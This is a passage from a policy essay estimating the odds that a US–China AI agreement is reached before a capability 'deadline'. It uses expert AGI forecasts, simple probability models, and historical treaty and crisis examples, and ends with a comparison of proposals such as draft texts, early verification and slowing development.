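The deadline is the date after which an agreement could no longer do much good, which may not be the date on which someone builds AGI. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model, Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test. Even if both were right, governments could still negotiate about the same things as in August. For limits on training, a better deadline is when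 a developer loses control of a system or one country gains a lead that others can't reverse. Rules on deepfakes may have no deadline, since a late rule still prevents later harm.

### An estimate from 2023

Guest left open whether governments would become alarmed early enough for a strict agreement to help. A follow-up forecast from 2023 gave at least a 40% chance that there would be enough time. It gave a 44% chance that American policy elites were already having their risk awareness moment, and a little over a 50% chance that Chinese elites were. If neither had, it gave a 60% chance that the moment would come by 2026. The forecaster would have guessed that the talks would take one or two years but deferred to Guest's estimate of four, and allowed up to another year to get inspections working.

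A risk awareness moment in 2026 would therefore lead to working inspections in about 2031. That looked early enough because the forecast relied on a review of predictions in which the median date for transformative AI was 2045, about 14 years later. Transformative AI here means AI that could raise the world's economic growth from 2–3% a year to more than 20%.

The 40% is only the chance of having enough time. Guest thought serious talks also had about a 40% chance, even after governments became alarmed. Multiplying the two gives about a 16% chance of an agreement in time.

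### How forecasts of AI have changed

Some people who build AI now expect much earlier dates. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years, or between late 2028 and late 2029. Earlier in 2026 he had said three to five years. *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (Digg, 2026) reports that in November Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%.

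Hassabis and Legg may disagree less than their dates suggest, because Legg's date is for a "minimal" AGI, which would be less capable than the system Hassabis has in mind. Hassabis means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has proposed testing whether a system that knew only what people knew in 1911 could work out general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915.

Both work for a company that gains from optimism about AI, but company leaders have recently forecast AI progress better than most. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. The public and superforecasters, who have the best records on world events, underestimated AI the most. AI researchers underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers forecast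 when AI would solve an open mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, and their median answer was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027.

Todd suggests correcting company leaders' forecasts on the basis that what they said would happen in six months took between six and eighteen. The same correction turns Hassabis's two to three years into two to nine, or late 2028 to late 2035. Applying a rule from six-month forecasts to longer ones is a guess, but even late 2035 is about ten years before the 2045 median.

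However, most of the forecasts that AI beat were about test scores and revenue. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there haven't been any. The review behind the 2023 estimate gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2025, and that year passed without 20% growth. AGI as Hassabis defines it could therefore arrive well before AI transforms the economy.

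Hassabis's dates leave very little time for a negotiation like the one Guest described. If governments became alarmed on 1 January 2027 and the deadline fell between October 2028 and October 2029, Guest's distribution would give a 3% to 20% chance of signing in time, assuming serious talks happened. Including his doubt about whether they would happen lowers the chance to between 1% and 8%.

### A simple model of the deadline

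We can treat the agreement and the deadline as two events and ask which comes first. Let A be the median wait for an agreement and D the median wait for the deadline. If each has a constant yearly rate and neither affects the other, the rates are 0.693 ÷ A and 0.693 ÷ D. The chance that the agreement comes first is its share of the combined rate, which simplifies to:

**chance that agreement comes first = D ÷ (A + D)**

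| Median wait for agreement (A) | D = 2 years | D = 4 years | D = 10 years | D = 20 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 years | 33% | 50% | 71% | 83% |
| 10 years | 17% | 29% | 50% | 67% |
| 20 years | 9% | 17% | 33% | 50% |

The chance that an agreement comes in time depends only on the ratio of the expected wait for the agreement to the expected wait for the deadline. An agreement expected to take 20 years has an even chance if the deadline is also expected in 20 years, while one expected to take four years has only a one-in-three chance if the deadline is expected in two.

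The value of A should come from the June 2026 Metaculus forecasts rather than Guest's four years, because Guest counted from a risk awareness moment and covered only successful talks. The Metaculus forecasters put the chance that the US and China would sign any AI treaty before 2040 at 45%. If the chance of signing is the same each year, that implies a median wait of about 16 years. With a deadline four years away, the chance of agreement in time is 4 ÷ 20, or 20%. This may be a little too low, because the forecasters had probably allowed for the possibility that AI would make a treaty impossible before 2040.

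The model's constant rates allow a treaty as soon as next month, which raises the chance that the event expected later will come first. Guest gave negotiations a narrower spread, with a 90% chance of falling between half and twice the median. If both waits had that spread, the chance that an agreement with a median of 20 years would come before a deadline with a median of four would fall from 17% to less than 1%. But nobody can date the deadline that precisely, so the true chance is probably between those two figures.

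The two events also affect each other. Fast progress could alarm governments and speed up talks, or it could make the prize look so large that they refuse to talk. In an invented example, fast AI with a deadline of two years and slow AI with a deadline of ten are equally likely:

| Effect of fast AI on the talks | Chance if AI is fast | Chance if AI is slow | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None, so A is 10 years either way | 17% | 50% | 33% |
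| Alarm cuts A to 4 years | 33% | 50% | 42% |
| Higher stakes raise A to 20 years | 9% | 50% | 30% |

In this example, alarm raises the chance of agreement more than higher stakes lower it, because that chance was already low in the fast case. The events of autumn 2026 offer some evidence for both effects. Company heads asked for a slowdown partly because AI was doing more of its own development, and the US and China soon agreed on an incident channel. But Trump still opposed strong regulation.

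### If governments keep changing their minds

Leicht expects preventive treaties to fail because governments keep changing their minds about AI during the talks, which leaves politicians with little reason to trust what their officials agreed. But waiting until every government understands AI might mean acting too late.

His argument explains why a treaty that takes twice as long can be much more than twice as hard to finish. Suppose changes of mind come at random, and each one sends negotiators back to the start. Then:

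**average wait = (e^(changes per year × years needed) − 1) ÷ changes per year**

At an invented rate of one change every two years, an agreement that needs one uninterrupted year takes 1.3 years on average. One that needs two years takes 3.4, and one that needs four takes almost 13.

In practice, talks rarely start over. The EU's AI Act, Leicht's main example, still passed after ChatGPT was released. But it needed only a majority, while a US–China agreement would need both governments to want it at the same time.

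Leicht also thought that most governments had not yet noticed how important AI was. He pointed to an American plan that sorted countries into three tiers and gave only the first unlimited access to advanced chips. India was placed in the second tier and the EU was split between two, yet neither fought hard over it. That evidence is weaker now, because 163 countries sent delegations to the UN's first AI dialogue in July 2026. But if his theory is right, governments' realization that AI is important also upsets agreements already under negotiation.

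He concludes that international agreements on AI will be narrow and reactive. They might follow an attack with an AI-designed pathogen, the spread of dangerous systems to rogue states, or an arms race that had become too expensive. His model is the 2015 deal on Iran's nuclear programme, which dealt with one risk from one country and which the US, China and Russia all supported. But reactive agreements can still be slow. The Iran deal came 13 years after the country's secret nuclear sites became public in 2002, and the US abandoned it in 2018.

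### Waiting for a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues think rapid progress may become possible only when the consequences of doing nothing are too serious to ignore. A crisis gives leaders less time to decide and makes it harder for anyone to veto a response. But the opportunity is brief, because attention fades and opponents regroup.

Their paper suggests that some kinds of crisis are much more useful than others. In 2008 banks failed in all the major economies at once, experts understood how the trouble spread, and central banks and the G20 already existed to respond. COVID-19 killed millions of people, but governments argued over its origin, distrusted experts and competed for vaccines, while the World Health Organization had no power to enforce a common response. Prospects are best when harm falls on all the major powers about equally, the cause is clear, people trust the experts, and institutions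 are ready to act.

An AI failure that froze markets in both New York and Shanghai might meet these conditions, but a cyberattack by an AI agent might not if the United States blamed China for it. Losing control of AI, which campaigners fear most, could harm everyone equally, but it might leave nobody able to negotiate.

A crisis could also come too late. Suppose the median waits for a suitable crisis and for the deadline are both four years. The crisis then has a 50% chance of coming before the deadline, but governments still have to reach an agreement in the time left. If that takes a median of four more years, the chance of an agreement in time is 50% × 50%, or 25%. If texts drafted in advance cut the second wait to one year, the chance would rise to 40%. Drafting couldn't raise it above 50%, because it doesn't make the crisis come sooner.

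Even an agreement that came in time could be a bad one. Leicht warns against repeating the Treaty of Versailles, which leaders wrote in 1919 when voters wanted to punish Germany and experts had little influence. He blames the treaty for helping to destroy German democracy, though historians disagree about how much it contributed. Wilkinson and colleagues note that poorer countries had little say in the banking rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis. The first conventions after Chernobyl had the milder fault of not addressing reactor safety.

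The usual remedy is to draft the agreement before the crisis. Wilkinson and colleagues cite the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which added a group of refrigerants called HFCs to the Montreal Protocol. The US had led work on a draft years before governments were ready to accept one. But there was no disaster in 2016, so the example supports having a draft ready more than waiting for a crisis. Governments would also need to agree in advance on the draft's scope and main duties, which are often the hardest parts to settle.

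### If institutions set the pace

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to improve quickly but think people and organisations will determine how fast it changes society. AI might speed up the discovery of new drugs, for example, but clinical trials would still take years unless regulators found faster ways to test the drugs. Kapoor and Narayanan developed this view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which treats AI as a technology like electricity and the internet.

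If they are right, D is longer for many of AI's effects than forecasts of AGI suggest. They would predict what Todd found, that AI beat most forecasts without large effects on GDP or jobs. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers, where it has improved rapidly, and on open-ended work. When they tested whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. That is some evidence against a sudden acceleration in which AI takes over AI research, though they plan to repeat the test with newer models.

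Their argument is strong for harms that depend on widespread adoption, such as mass unemployment. It is much weaker for a cyberattack or a loss of control inside a laboratory, since either could happen before hospitals or banks reorganise around AI. Governments could therefore have decades to write international rules on AI in medicine but only a few years to limit the most dangerous training runs.

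Kapoor and colleagues also doubt that restricting AI should be the main defence. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they would put more effort into making society resilient. Resilience reduces the damage from a late agreement. It also makes the deadline less strict, because governments that can withstand a first disaster have another chance to negotiate.

### What to do about it

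People who accept similar timelines still recommend different things. Most of their proposals try to shorten the wait for agreement, but some would push the deadline back or reduce the need for an international agreement:

| Proposal | How it could help | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open talks now | Starts the wait for agreement earlier | Priorities may change before the talks end |
| Keep draft texts ready | Shortens talks after a crisis | Needs a suitable crisis in time |
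| Build verification early | Removes a likely cause of delay | Governments may still refuse access |
| Rely on national law | Needs no foreign consent | Binds only one country or market |
| Use AI to help negotiate | Speeds up drafting and the search for compromises | Drafting is rarely the longest part |
| Slow AI development | Pushes the deadline back | May itself require an agreement |

Perlo's case for opening talks at once is strongest if the deadline is some way off but agreement takes decades. Leicht would reply that the terms will be out of date before anyone signs. But early talks can be useful even if they fail. In 1963, for example, after years of deadlock over a nuclear test ban, negotiators settled a narrower treaty in ten days. Hassabis worries that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation" and would wait until people understand AI better. Kanchwala notes the tension between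 this view and a report that Hassabis had warned of a serious security incident within about two years unless governments and companies raised safety standards.

Preparing verification looks useful on almost any timeline, because inspections would probably be the hardest part of an agreement and engineers can work on them before diplomats meet. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes that countries build AI agents that follow instructions unless doing so would breach a particular treaty. A government could then promise, for example, that its agents wouldn't attack another country's power grid, and that country would have less need for intrusive monitoring of the agents' instructions. It would still have to check that the agents in use were the ones the treaty described. The proposal covers only agents that governments deploy, so it wouldn't by itself stop a company from training a dangerous system.

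National law could work fastest in the US. Leicht points out that if Americans wanted to change how companies build AI, they could do most of it through their own state and federal institutions, but the Trump administration has tried to stop states from regulating AI. The usual objection to a US law is that it would leave Chinese developers free to continue, but it would still reduce the danger from the country that builds most of the leading systems.

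Some advocates hope that AI can make diplomacy faster. In one proposal, the US would commit in advance to pausing advanced AI development for a month once an expert panel judged that AI progress was about to accelerate dramatically. Governments that also paused could join a convention and use AI to help draft treaties. The talks would then happen when the danger was clearer and the tools were better. But a month is very short. The conference that completed the UN Charter in 1945 took two months, working from a draft the major powers had prepared the year before. The plan also assumes that the US would be more than a month ahead of its rivals and that the acceleration would take months or years rather than days.

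Better drafting tools would probably save little time, because most of the delay in past cases came before governments agreed on what to draft. AI could help more by showing leaders what they risk or by analysing inspection data, but the systems best able to do this would arrive close to the deadline.

Slowing development is the most direct response to a short deadline. In the model, doubling the time to the deadline helps as much as halving the wait for agreement. With a 16-year wait and a four-year deadline, either change raises the chance of agreement in time from 20% to 33%. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can gain valuable time, but they object when preserving the status quo becomes a goal in itself. A slowdown by a few leading companies wouldn't need a treaty, so it could begin much sooner. The time gained would depend on how far behind their competitors were, since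 a company three months behind could catch up during a three-month pause.
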